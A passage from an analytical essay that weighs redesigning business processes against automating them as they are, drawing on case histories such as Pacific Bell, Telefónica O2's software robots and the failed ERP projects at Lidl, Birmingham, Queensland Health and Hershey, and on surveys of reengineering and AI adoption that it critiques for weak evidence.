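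Pacific Bell's results fit poorly with Hammer's view that reengineering is all or nothing. In the hypothetical factory with old and quick-change machines, making only one of two complementary changes lost money. Pacific Bell made only some of the changes it had designed, in different combinations, yet every region with a cost figure showed a gain. The changes it left out may explain why no region reached the 75 percent target, but that target was deliberately ambitious, and nobody knows whether the full design could have achieved it.

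The project also shows how quickly accounts of a case can come to overstate its results. Davenport and Nohria wrote that Pacific Bell's coordinators now provided service in "no more than 2.3 days", but that figure was the average from a short trial with four volunteers, not a maximum for everyday work. They added that orders using the prepared packages, 80 percent of the total, were usually finished the same day, although Stoddard and colleagues found that none of the five pilot regions had adopted the packages.

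### What the founders took back

Mutual Benefit had made a point of hiring and training disadvantaged local people, but Davenport and Nohria report that few of them could master the new job of case manager. The staff who could not do it felt betrayed, and some picketed the headquarters. Hammer's article mentions new pay scales and career paths at the company, but not these employees.

He became much less diplomatic as reengineering grew popular. *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering* (Strassmann, 1994) collected his remarks from interviews, including his advice to deal with resistance using "a bloody ax". Strassmann argued for gradual improvement led by the people who do the work, partly because they know why the existing steps are there. Davenport also had doubts by then, and in *Reengineering* (Davenport and Stoddard, 1994) he and Stoddard complained that the popular literature relied more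 on hype than on research.

Starting in 1995, Hammer, Champy and Davenport all apologized in print. According to Kleiner in *strategy+business*, Hammer did so in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, Champy in the magazine *Across the Board* and Davenport in *Fast Company*, and each said in effect that they had forgotten about people. Heaton quotes Hammer as admitting he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension". Davenport told Kleiner that he was visiting Pacific Bell around 1994 when the company announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. He knew that Pacific Bell's designs were nowhere near complete enough to show how many people the work would need.

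The three men apologized for how companies had carried out reengineering, but they did not conclude that companies should automate their processes unchanged. Still, the apologies weaken the usual advice to redesign first. A manager who relies on the success stories may compare automation with a redesign that works, but her own redesign might fail. Hammer and Champy themselves put the failure rate at 50 to 70 percent. If a failed redesign would drive out experienced staff, automating the existing steps for modest savings may be the better choice.

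### The case for leaving the steps alone

Software can raise output without a redesign of the jobs around it. The collections division of the US Internal Revenue Service, which pursues overdue taxes, had split the work among six functions. Davenport and Nohria report that the division collected much more money and reduced its backlog with a new computer system for tracking cases, while using fewer employees and offices. But supervisors also used the system to time calls and absences, and more staff quit. Productivity and job satisfaction improved together only after the agency gave whole cases to teams.

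A stronger example is robotic process automation at Telefónica O2, a British mobile phone company. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the company had been moving back-office work to India since 2004. By 2009 it had about 375 people there, wages were rising, and there was little work left to move.

In 2010 the company tested scripts, which it called robots, on two simple tasks. One was the SIM swap, in which a customer gets a new SIM card but keeps the same number. The robot logged in with its own password and worked so fast that the security team took it for an intruder. The team tracked down Wayne Butterfield, the head of the back office, who had not told them about the test.

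O2's IT department already had software for building automated processes and thought it would work as well as robots. A team automated two processes with the software in three weeks, compared with two weeks using robots. The two methods differed in labor costs because the IT department's software needed professional developers, whereas back-office staff could learn to configure robots in about three months. O2 projected that automating ten processes with robots would pay back its cost in ten months and earn nearly £1 million over three years, while the IT department's method would take up to three years to break even.

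By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35 percent of its back-office total. Three employees had configured them. Lacity and colleagues report a payback period of 12 months and a three-year return of 650 to 800 percent, or roughly 220 to 270 percent a year on average. A later version of the study, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives a lower figure of up to 200 percent a year. Customers also made over 80 percent fewer calls to chase up their requests.

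These returns may be too high, because Blue Prism, which sold the software, sponsored the research, and many of the figures come from Butterfield, who had championed the project. The 2015 paper reports no license price or total cost, so readers cannot recalculate the return. But even a quarter of the reported return would have made automating the steps a good investment.

Before O2 bought any robots, though, it had begun to remove pointless steps and simplify others, so it was not automating a broken process, or at least not the most broken parts. For years, staff had checked hundreds of thousands of orders to make sure they had shipped, although the ordering process was 99.99 percent accurate. As Hammer would have recommended, O2 deleted that check instead of automating it.

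This cleanup contributed surprisingly little. Removing and simplifying processes cut the number of staff by 10 percent. With the robots, O2's Indian supplier needed about 250 people for the back-office work, and O2 estimated that it would have needed close to 500 without them. At Ford, redesign promised far more than new computers did, but at O2 automation apparently saved more than the cleanup. O2's cleanup was much less radical than Ford's redesign, so these cases don't show which approach is better, but they suggest that it depends on how staff spend their time. Ford's clerks spent theirs on avoidable mismatches, while O2's staff were doing a huge number of simple tasks that customers wanted done.

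The robots also caused at least one new problem. When customers could order the iPhone in advance, some excitedly placed the same order several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that they wanted one phone, but the robot shipped them several. This small, real case of added harm works the same way as the duplicate invoices that only an experienced clerk would catch. O2 responded by adding rules that its staff had never needed to write down.

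Keeping the robots running took work too. At first they were two to three times slower than people, and O2 needed about 16 weeks to fix the computers they ran on. The central machine, which had coordinated 20 robots, then failed when their number quadrupled. According to Butterfield, the Blue Prism software itself had gone down only a handful of times in five years.

That record includes little about the long-term cost of maintenance. A robot depends on the screens of the programs it was configured to use, so if O2 replaces one of those programs, someone has to reconfigure and test every robot that works with it. The cost could make O2 put off replacing an old program, which would be entrenchment. Lacity and colleagues give no annual maintenance figure, and their account ends in 2015, when O2 was still adding robots. The best case for automating existing steps therefore provides strong evidence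 of early savings but little evidence about what happens when the firm wants to change something.

### Mechanisms and frequencies

A good case history can show how something happens. Ford's clerks were busy because three documents did not match, and paying on receipt removed one of them. Readers can check whether their own firm has the same problem. One case can also refute a claim that something always happens. Pacific Bell gained from a partial redesign, so partial redesigns do not always fail.

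But success stories alone can't show how often redesign works. A consultant's ten successes could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000, and the stories would read the same. The same limit applies to O2's robots, and to its duplicate phones as evidence of harm. Estimating a frequency requires counting all the attempts, including those nobody wrote about.

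## Case histories: failed ERP projects

The procedures built into an ERP package rarely match the buyer's own, so the buyer can either change how its staff work to fit the package or customize the software to fit its existing procedures. Customizing may mean paying programmers to preserve a rule nobody needs, while adopting the package's process may remove a useful step that only looked odd.

Software companies usually advise buyers to adopt the software's standard process. In late 1999 the magazine CFO quoted Kevin McKay, who ran the American arm of the German software maker SAP, telling buyers to modify the code only "as a last resort". One reason is that a new version usually changes the database and the data-entry screens and can wipe out the customer's additions, so the customer has to keep retesting them for years. A firm that customizes keeps its old process and makes the vendor's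 improvements expensive to accept, so the old process is likely to become entrenched.

Adoption can fail when the software's standard process suits a different kind of business. CFO reported that the American waste company Allied Waste was scrapping a $150 million SAP system, inherited when it bought a competitor, because it felt the system did not fit its business practices. Calleam's *Lidl Stiftung & Co. KG* calls the difference between what a package can do and what the buyer wants the "requirements gap". A wider gap makes the package harder to customize.

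### Lidl

The German discount grocer Lidl chose to customize. It worked for about seven years on replacing its own inventory system with eLWIS, a system based on SAP's retail package. *World's largest SAP Retail project on the SAP HANA platform*, a 2015 press release from KPS, a consultancy on the project, describes a single process template for some 10,000 stores in 26 countries. At that point the system was running in 100 Austrian stores.

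Lidl stopped the project in July 2018 and went back to its old system. The cost is usually given as about €500 million. RetailDetail takes this figure from the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, and it appears to be an outside estimate.

The best-known explanation is that SAP's software valued stock at the price customers would pay, while Lidl used the price it had paid. According to *Lidl cancels SAP introduction having sunk €500 million into it*, Lidl feared it would lose a competitive edge by switching, so it had the software adapted. RetailDetail reports that costs rose and efficiency fell, and that several hundred consultants worked on the project at one point. MRPeasy's *Lidl cancels SAP ERP implementation after spending 500M Euro and seven years*, which translates a German press report, adds that the adapted version ran only in small markets such as Austria and Northern Ireland and was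 unsuitable for countries with high turnover.

The failure doesn't show that Lidl's way of valuing stock was a bad process. Lidl had grown to about 10,000 stores with it, and the package assumed a different method. This mismatch may not fully explain the failure. In its letter to staff, Lidl said only that the goals were "not achievable with justifiable effort". rvsoapbox's *standardizing processes worldwide* (2018), a blog post written without inside information, points out that other large programs have failed because standardizing processes is hard in itself. By 2024 Lidl was setting up another new ERP system with help from its parent group's programmers, according to DRC Discount Retail Consulting's *Germany* (2024).

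### Birmingham City Council

In 2019, Birmingham City Council, in England, budgeted just under £20 million to replace its SAP system with Oracle Fusion, a package for accounts, payroll and personnel. The council's rule was "adopt, not adapt", meaning that it would change its processes to fit the software, but it customized the software anyway. The system went live in April 2022, a year late.

One of the worst failures was a custom-built tool for bank reconciliation, the routine check of the council's books against its bank statements. The tool did not work, and the council could not produce accounts fit for an audit. About £2 billion of transactions ended up in the wrong place, and for more than 18 months the system lacked a basic protection against fraud, a record of who had changed what. Staff spent £5.3 million worth of time fixing problems by hand.

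Most of these details come from Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), a blog post that draws on council papers and press reports. Birmingham City Council decided to start its Oracle project again, and the rebuilt system went live in August 2026. In November the program's director told the audit committee that the system had no "showstopper" faults and that the two attempts had cost £128.1 million. That figure excludes schools, which the original budget covered. In January the council had forecast a total of £144.4 million by 2027/28. Researchers at the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab included lost savings and weaker tax collection, and estimated the damage at £216.5 million.

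Earlier cost figures vary, even between accounts of the same auditor's report in February 2025. *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m* gave £109 million, and Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* gave £171 million. The council's own later figure is a better guide to what it has spent.

That auditor, Grant Thornton, mainly blamed management. It called oversight by councillors and senior officers "absent or ineffective", in a culture where staff felt that bad news was unwelcome, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council*. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* also identifies poor governance and a failure to understand risk as central findings. The council froze the design only two weeks before launch. One of the auditors told councillors that nobody had tested four core parts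 of the system, including the main accounts and bank reconciliation. These findings cover only the council, because Grant Thornton assessed the suppliers in a separate, confidential report.

Birmingham City Council issued a section 114 notice, roughly a declaration of bankruptcy, in September 2023. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) identifies several causes, although people often say that software bankrupted the city. Early explanations blamed a bill for equal-pay claims, which may have been overstated. This drew attention away from the Oracle software, and from years of tight budgets and growing demand for services.

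Little in the published findings suggests that the council's old accounting procedures were bad, and it had run its SAP system for years. But it managed a software project badly. This fits the slogan about broken processes less well than it fits Strassmann's claim that computers make things worse under inferior management.

### Queensland Health

The payroll failure at Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state, is the best documented of the four because the state held a public inquiry. Richard Chesterman, the retired judge who led it, could demand documents from both the government and IBM, the main contractor. His report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013), traces the failure to a 2002 plan to run finance and payroll for all state departments on standard systems.

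Queensland Health was the hardest department to standardize. About 80,000 staff worked under 12 industrial awards, which set legal minimum pay and conditions, and six other agreements. Together these created more than 200 allowances and as many as 24,000 combinations of pay. The old payroll program, LATTICE, could not process many of the calculations without manual help, or handle a new pay deal the department was negotiating.

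IBM won the contract for the whole program in December 2007 at a price of A$98 million. By October 2008 it had met none of the performance criteria and was forecasting a cost of A$181 million. The state gave up on the wider program in January 2009 and kept only the Queensland Health payroll.

Queensland Health's new payroll system went live on March 14, 2010, after ten aborted attempts. Many staff received the wrong pay or none at all. After months of repairs the system worked, but it needed about 1,000 people to process each fortnight's pay, or one for every 80 employees. The Chesterman inquiry reported an estimate that the system would cost A$1.2 billion over the next eight years. Running a payroll for 80,000 people would have cost something with any system, so the full amount is not the cost of the failure, although people often quote it that way.

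Chesterman named two main causes: unwarranted urgency and a lack of diligence by state officials. The state had known since 2004 that LATTICE's supplier would stop supporting it in 2008, but it made no proper plan to replace the system and then rushed. Officials based the new system's scope on the payroll of the Department of Housing, which was far smaller and simpler than Queensland Health's. They never explained clearly to IBM what Queensland Health needed, and IBM did little to find out. When the system fell short of the standards for launch, officials lowered them, despite a clear warning from the company running the tests. The system had 2,422 known defects at launch, according to Queensland Government (2013), a minister's statement attacking the previous government.

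Still, the pay rules mattered. Chesterman thought this might be the most spectacular failed attempt to impose "a uniform solution on a highly complicated and individualised agency". He also found that both the business processes and the software had deficiencies at launch, and that each kind made the effects of the other worse. This supports the slogan more directly than anything in the published findings on Birmingham.

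The same program did better with finance software, which ran in about 12 agencies. Agencies probably differed less in how they paid suppliers than in how they paid nurses on night shifts. Chesterman also quotes a regulator in Western Australia who had reviewed a similar program there. The regulator said that modifying one system to meet every agency's needs made it expensive and prone to error, while a standard version imposed large integration costs on the agencies.

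### Hershey

In its 1997 annual report, the American chocolate maker Hershey Foods announced a new system based on SAP's R/3 package that would cost about $80 million and be fully running during 1999. The design also included software from two other companies and covered almost every step from a salesperson entering an order to its delivery. By late 1999 Hershey expected to spend $115 million to $120 million, including repairs.

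Hershey started the first part, mostly purchasing and accounts, in January 1999, apparently without serious trouble. It planned to start the second part, which included orders, billing and links to the warehouses, in the slow month of April. Development and testing were unfinished in April, according to *RE* (Osborne, 1999), a mailing-list message that excerpts the *Wall Street Journal*. Hershey moved the launch to July, when Halloween orders begin to arrive. The company then had trouble entering orders and sending the details to its warehouses. Candy piled up in storage while some stores ran out.

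Hershey Foods' *Form 10-Q* (1999), its quarterly report to the US financial regulator, shows third-quarter sales down 12 percent from the year before. CFO magazine attributed the whole drop to the failed ERP launch, but Hershey had also sold its pasta business that January. Hershey's *Proxy Statement* puts the sales lost with that business at $343.8 million for the year, or about $86 million a quarter. Excluding pasta, third-quarter sales fell by roughly 6 percent.

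Hershey's sales for the whole year fell by 2.8 percent, or $114 million, excluding pasta and a Russian business it had left. The corporate computing magazine Baseline estimated that Hershey lost about $150 million in sales that year, which is plausible if sales would otherwise have grown slightly.

The causes are harder to establish because Hershey refused to discuss them with Baseline. The CFO blamed the busy season and the decision to launch three companies' software together. Hershey's chairman told shareholders that the warehouses had already been in difficulty before the launch. The company had bought the candy maker Leaf in 1996, which expanded its product base by 30 percent, and its distribution system was strained during 1998. David Menicheschi, Hershey's director of distribution, later told SupplyChainBrain that staff had been shuttling candy between the main centers and overflow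 warehouses, and that the company had stored some in its factories.

This improvised storage may have caused much of the trouble. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Hershey's Bitter Lesson in ERP Implementation* (2008), Hershey kept holiday candy wherever it could find space, including spare rooms that the new system did not list as storage. This had worked with more manual methods, presumably because people knew where they had put the candy, but the software could not find stock in unlisted rooms. The article's account of the spare rooms agrees with Menicheschi's. Its suggestion that Hershey could have saved its season by outsourcing its warehouses is doubtful, because another Hershey manager had told SupplyChainBrain that outside firms had run them for years.

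### Sorting the causes

A failed launch supports the slogan only if the old process was faulty and that fault did some of the damage.

| Project | Was the old process faulty? | What probably did most of the damage | Support for the slogan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidl | No sign of it | Customizing a package that did not fit | None |
| Birmingham | No published evidence | Untested software and weak oversight | None so far |
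| Queensland Health | Partly: very complicated pay rules | Rushed planning and lowered standards for launch | Partial: added harm, some entrenchment |
| Hershey | Partly: overcrowded, improvised storage | Launching too much at once in the busy season | Partial: temporary added harm |

None of the four projects is a clear case of automating a broken process, though two partly support the idea. Lidl carried its old stock valuation into the new software, Birmingham carried over procedures it had promised to change, and Queensland Health carried over thousands of pay combinations. There is good evidence that the old practice was itself a problem only at Queensland Health, and even there the state could not simply drop pay rules it had agreed with its workforce.

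Hershey is harder to classify. It introduced new processes along with the software instead of automating its existing ones. Its improvised storage was inefficient but worked until the software arrived, so Hershey is partly a case of new software breaking a working process. The evidence that its distribution already had problems is unusually good, because Hershey began planning a new distribution center in 1997, two years before the launch. At the other three companies, most descriptions of the problems were written after the failure.

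Birmingham and Queensland Health both seem to have been worse off for years than they would have been with their old systems, at least while those systems kept running. Bad processes were not the main cause of this harm. Hershey recovered within about a year, and Lidl lost a great deal of money on a system that most of its stores never used. Testing the lower-return claim requires a comparison group, which these four failures don't provide.

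The old systems provide better evidence of entrenchment. LATTICE could not handle a new pay agreement, so software chosen years earlier was limiting what the department could agree with its staff. RetailDetail reports that Lidl's old inventory system had reached its limits, yet the company went back to it after spending an estimated €500 million on a replacement.

### Hershey's second attempt

Hershey soon had better results with packaged software. In 2000 it opened the new distribution center and installed a standard warehouse package there. It changed the code for a few special needs, such as rotating products and billing for complicated shipments. One manager told SupplyChainBrain that Hershey otherwise kept the package "as vanilla as possible". Staff spent about six weeks moving stock between Hershey's own buildings before they shipped anything to a customer.

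Menicheschi reported that orders were arriving faster and more often on time, and that the system's record of stock locations was 99.96 percent accurate. The center nearly halved the time an order took compared with the year before. That comparison overstates the improvement because the year before included the failed launch, and a building with far more space would have helped with any software. But Hershey also closed several overflow warehouses, which removed much of the shuttling that had burdened it in 1999.

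In 2002 Hershey upgraded its SAP system in 11 months, 20 percent under budget and without disrupting customers, according to Hershey Foods (2002). This source is a press release promoting Hershey, SAP and the consultancy Accenture, so it is not neutral. Even so, the upgrade makes it hard to argue that SAP's software was simply wrong for the company. Hershey had improved both its warehouses and its testing by then, and the results cannot show which mattered more.

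### Hindsight and famous disasters

These four failures are famous partly because they were huge and hard to hide. Birmingham and Queensland had to answer to the public, and Hershey to its shareholders. A small private firm can abandon a system without anyone writing about it. A firm with messy processes whose new system works well gets even less attention, although it would be the best evidence against the slogan. CFO wrote in 1999 that thousands of companies had installed R/3 since 1992, many of them successfully, though none without problems. Surveys of IT cost overruns are meant to measure how often projects go wrong.

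The investigators' instructions also shaped their findings. The government asked Chesterman to examine purchasing, contracts and project management, not whether a hospital service needs 24,000 pay combinations. Grant Thornton examined how the council had run the project. Neither was likely to name a bad process as the main cause, so the official reports may understate how much bad processes contributed.

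Hindsight can make ordinary decisions look like obvious mistakes. Critics of Hershey blamed its all-at-once launch, but CFO also describes ADC Telecommunications, which launched R/3 all at once and finished on time and under budget. ADC's finance chief advised other firms to change their processes instead of the code. Managers at Hershey and Lidl also had some reason for confidence. Hershey's Canadian business had installed an SAP system successfully the year before the American failure, and SAP gave Lidl an award in 2017, the year before Lidl abandoned its SAP project.

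Whether a project is called a failure can depend on how managers respond when it runs into trouble. *Déjà vu in retail* (Färbinger, 2019) contrasts Lidl with an Austrian retailer whose SAP project had also collapsed, but whose head of IT did not switch the system off. If a firm like that later gets its software working, its early trouble will probably not appear on a list of ERP disasters.

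## Surveys and quoted failure rates

Consultants have said since the 1990s that 70 percent of reengineering projects fail, and newspapers reported in 2025 that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail. Neither figure comes from a proper count of attempts, which is needed to establish a failure rate because the case histories don't provide one.

### Where the 70 percent came from

Hammer and Champy wrote in 1993 that 50 to 70 percent of organizations that try reengineering "do not achieve the dramatic results they intended". They called this an "unscientific estimate", in a passage reprinted in Entrepreneur's *Debunked*. A company could fall short of the dramatic results it intended and still gain a lot. Pacific Bell cut its cost per order by more than a third in every region that could measure it, but by this standard it failed, because it missed a far more ambitious target.

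Other writers soon dropped the qualifications. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* opens by saying that 70 percent of reengineering efforts fail "according to the concept's own inventor", and concludes that a chief executive has a 30 percent chance of success. Kleiner wrote in strategy+business that a series of studies had established that 70 percent or more of these projects "had actually made things worse", but he named none of the studies. Hammer and Champy had guessed how many firms were disappointed, not how many ended up worse off.

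Hammer disowned the figure in a 1995 book, writing that "there is no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering", according to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a former consultant's history of the claim. The figure still spread, and people applied it well beyond reengineering. In 2000, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School called it a "brutal fact" that about 70 percent of all change initiatives fail, but gave no source.

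In 2011 the British management scholar Mark Hughes examined five prominent versions of the claim and found no valid evidence for any of them. They came from Hammer and Champy's 1993 book, Beer and Nohria's article, one article each from Bain and McKinsey, and the work of John Kotter, a well-known writer on leadership. The Bain article relied on an earlier article, which relied on Beer and Nohria. Kotter gave an estimate from his own experience, and he counted changes as failures if they finished late or over budget, or if they were needed but never started.

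Hughes's paper then became a source for the claim it had criticized. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, recalls that the editors of a special issue of the journal *Human Relations* cited him for the statement that "the majority of change initiatives fail in some way". He asked for a correction, but the journal refused, replying that readers can always interpret an article in several ways.

None of this shows that change usually succeeds. Hughes doubts that anyone can measure a general failure rate, because the result depends on who judges the change and when, and most firms are making several changes at once. The consultancies' own surveys support his doubts. StrategyU lists recent ones with success rates from 12 to 88 percent. Bain's 12 percent counts a company as a success only if it fully met its original ambitions. The 88 percent comes from Prosci, a change-management firm, and covers only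 projects with excellent change management.

The number of companies that tried reengineering is better documented. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran 1999) cites a survey by CSC Index, the consultancy Champy ran, which found that 69 percent of US companies had some reengineering initiative in 1994. A 1996 Louis Harris poll found that 60 percent of the companies surveyed had undertaken a formal project in the previous two years, mostly to cut costs. CSC Index sold reengineering, and "some initiative" could mean one small project, so its figure may partly reflect how fashionable the word was. But if 69 percent of companies had tried reengineering and 70 percent of those had made things worse, it would have damaged nearly half of all US companies within a few years. Such an extraordinary claim would need much better evidence than an unnamed series of studies.

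### Measured cost overruns

Researchers can measure cost more easily than success. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is based on records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 organizations that agreed to share their records, out of 367 the researchers approached.

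Both estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677 of these projects. The median project cost about what its managers had estimated, and the median ERP project cost 10 percent less than estimated. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) had found a similar pattern in 1,355 public-sector projects, which cost $130 million on average. The typical project stayed within its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned.

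The averages are much worse than the medians because a few projects went far over budget. Projects in the larger sample cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. About 40 percent went over budget, and 495, or 11 percent, cost more than double their estimates. The worst overrun was on a small job to customize workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that among IT projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the overruns follow a power law, so very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The share of these projects that cost more than x times their estimates is roughly (x/2)^−1.3. Of every 100, about 41 cost more than four times their estimates and 16 more than eight times. Birmingham's Oracle project has cost more than six times its original budget. According to this formula, about 2 percent of all IT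 projects overrun that badly.

The 2022 article put 26.5 percent of the observations in the tail, meaning projects whose costs more than doubled. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that this was a share of only the projects that overran. Anyone who took it as a share of all IT projects would overstate the risk by a factor of two and a half.

An overrun measures a project's cost against its estimate, so it isn't evidence of a broken process. An optimistic estimate produces an overrun even when the work goes well, and a firm that spends twice its estimate on an excellent purchasing system may still come out ahead. Automating a pointless signature exactly on budget produces no overrun. These data also don't include a rating of each firm's process before the project began, so they can't be used to test the slogan. Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer a technical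 explanation for the extreme cases: a problem in one component can set off problems in others that depend on it.

Actual results are probably somewhat worse than these figures. The researchers left out canceled projects, so a case like Lidl's would not appear, and firms willing to share their records may manage projects better than most.

### The 95 percent figure for AI

On August 18, Fortune (2025) reported that only about 5 percent of generative AI pilots were quickly raising revenue, while most had little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Kahn (2025) wrote in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the figure had helped push down technology shares by the end of that week.

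Challapally and colleagues interviewed people from 52 organizations, collected survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. (Fortune gave the numbers as 150 interviews and 350 employees.) They reported how many organizations had reached each stage with two kinds of AI:

| | Looked into it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
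| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose tools such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 percent seems to include every organization outside the bottom right-hand cell. But 80 percent of the organizations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out that the remaining 5 percent is a quarter of the 20 percent that did run a pilot. General-purpose tools did much better, with four out of five pilots leading to successful use.

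The 5 percent is also very uncertain. If it came from the 52 interviews, as seems likely, it represents two or three organizations. The 52 were not a random sample, and the report acknowledges that organizations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from the rest. Even with a random sample of 52 and three successes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percent.

The report also defines success in three ways. Its summary equates the 5 percent with tools that "reached production". A note under the chart also requires that users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as use beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and says that the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Under the chart's definition, a tool that saved a little money would not count as a success, yet the summary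 says that 95 percent of organizations are "getting zero return". Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School made this objection within days and asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report, according to *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025).

Some of the report's critics also overreach. Wiblin says a quarter of the custom tools rapidly turned a profit, but an executive can notice a productivity gain in a project that loses money. Raynovich cites his own firm's collection of more than 130 success stories, though he admits the firm was looking for successes. The report's data are too weak to support either side.

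The explanation for the supposed failures also deserves some suspicion, because Challapally and colleagues blame tools that don't learn or remember and recommend agents that do, which is the kind of technology NANDA works on. They say successful buyers demanded tools customized to their existing processes, and that the savings came mainly from spending less on outside contractors and agencies, without changing how teams were organized. They don't tell firms to redesign their work first. If they are right, the successful firms were closer to as-is automation than to reengineering.

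Romero (2025) notes in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that ten weeks after the NANDA report became famous, a Wharton survey found that 75 percent of enterprises were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. Both reports could be accurate, because many projects will bring in slightly more than they cost, but far fewer will have a marked effect on profit.

### Larger surveys of executives

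Surveys that try to represent ordinary firms provide much better evidence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, whose executives were questioned between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, which helped to recruit senior people. In Britain and the United States, the organizers recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, so few people have a reason to pose as an executive.

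In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, a category that included robots and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41 percent used language models to write text. More than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee. These percentages include firms that don't use AI. But even if every firm that noticed a productivity effect used AI, those firms would make up only about 16 percent of AI users.

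The lack of a visible effect doesn't show that AI failed, because many firms had only recently started using it. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. The executives surveyed used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The survey is evidence against widespread added harm, at least as executives see it. In all four countries, firms that noticed an effect on productivity tended to report gains, and the average across all firms was a gain of 0.29 percent. Executives expected a further 1.4 percent over the next three years.

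The survey is less useful for testing the lower-return claim. More productive firms were more likely to use AI, but they may have been more productive before they adopted it. Yotzov and colleagues also did not grade how well each firm organized its work, so their averages could hide large gains at some firms and losses at others.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives at US firms in late 2025. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second estimate of productivity growth. The direct answers averaged about 1.7 percent at small firms and 2.1 percent at large ones in 2025, while the revenue and employment answers implied only 0.6 percent.

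Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, as in the J-curve, because staff are still learning and the improvements have yet to reach revenue. They may be right, since the executives' revenue and employment forecasts imply a gain of 1.8 percent in 2026, close to what the executives said they had already achieved. But the executives might also be optimistic about AI, which would raise both their forecasts and the gains they reported directly. The survey can't show which explanation is correct because it was taken before any delayed revenue would have appeared.

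As in earlier waves of technology, large firms are ahead, measured gains lag behind what managers perceive, and routine clerical jobs are the first to shrink. The main difference is in how firms pay. During the computer boom of the 1990s, companies invested heavily in equipment and software, which contributed about as much to growth in output per worker as total factor productivity did. Among the firms in this survey, extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the gain from AI. Most of their spending goes on subscriptions, services and training, and the median small firm planned to spend just $12,500 in 2026.

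That makes a failure on the scale of Lidl's unlikely at the typical firm, which can cancel a subscription far more easily than it can remove an ERP package. That also suggests that few firms have rebuilt their processes around AI, so we can't learn much from surveys of this period about what happens when they do.

### Redesign and profit in the same questionnaire

McKinsey produced the survey finding most often used to support redesign. *The State of AI* (March 2025) tested 25 company characteristics and found that redesigning workflows had the strongest link with generative AI's effect on operating profit. McKinsey's November 2025 survey found that the companies gaining most from AI were nearly three times as likely as others to have fundamentally redesigned individual workflows.

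Most companies in McKinsey's surveys still report no effect from AI on profit. The share reporting any effect was 39 percent in November 2025 and 37 percent in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, only 11 percent of firms reported an effect on productivity, but McKinsey asked different questions of a different group. McKinsey also found more companies using AI in 2025, 88 percent against 69 percent in the Yotzov survey.

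The link between redesign and profit fits the theory of complements and may well be causal. But McKinsey sells advice on redesign, and its survey can't show that redesign caused the profit. A successful first project might give a firm the money and confidence to redesign more of its work, in which case the profit came first. Or good managers might be better both at redesigning work and at making money from AI, whether or not the redesign contributed anything.

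A further problem arises because the same manager answers both questions. Suppose 200 managers fill in a questionnaire, and redesign has no effect on profit at any of their firms. Half of them are enthusiastic about AI and half are doubtful. Among the enthusiasts, 60 percent say their firm redesigned its workflows and 50 percent say AI raised profit. Among the doubters, the figures are 20 percent and 10 percent. Within each group, managers who report a redesign are no more likely than the others to report a profit. Putting the groups together gives this result:

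| | Managers | Report higher profit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report a redesign | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Report no redesign | 120 | 28 | 23% |

Redesign seems to make higher profit almost twice as likely, but the whole difference comes from the managers' attitudes. A larger survey would not fix this, because 20,000 managers with the same mix of attitudes would give the same percentages.

Real managers are probably not so easily swayed, but the executives in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues gave quite different answers about their firms' productivity depending on how the question was asked. Employees can be wrong too. StrategyU describes a study of restructuring at 11 American hospitals in which staff sometimes believed cost and quality had worsened when they had improved.

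McKinsey's research on corporate transformations in general has a similar weakness. In its 2021 survey, companies that took all 24 actions it asked about had a success rate of 78 percent, compared with 31 percent overall. Taking more actions may help, but some of these companies may have completed the list because they were already succeeding, since managers tend to abandon a transformation that is going badly before they get to the later actions.

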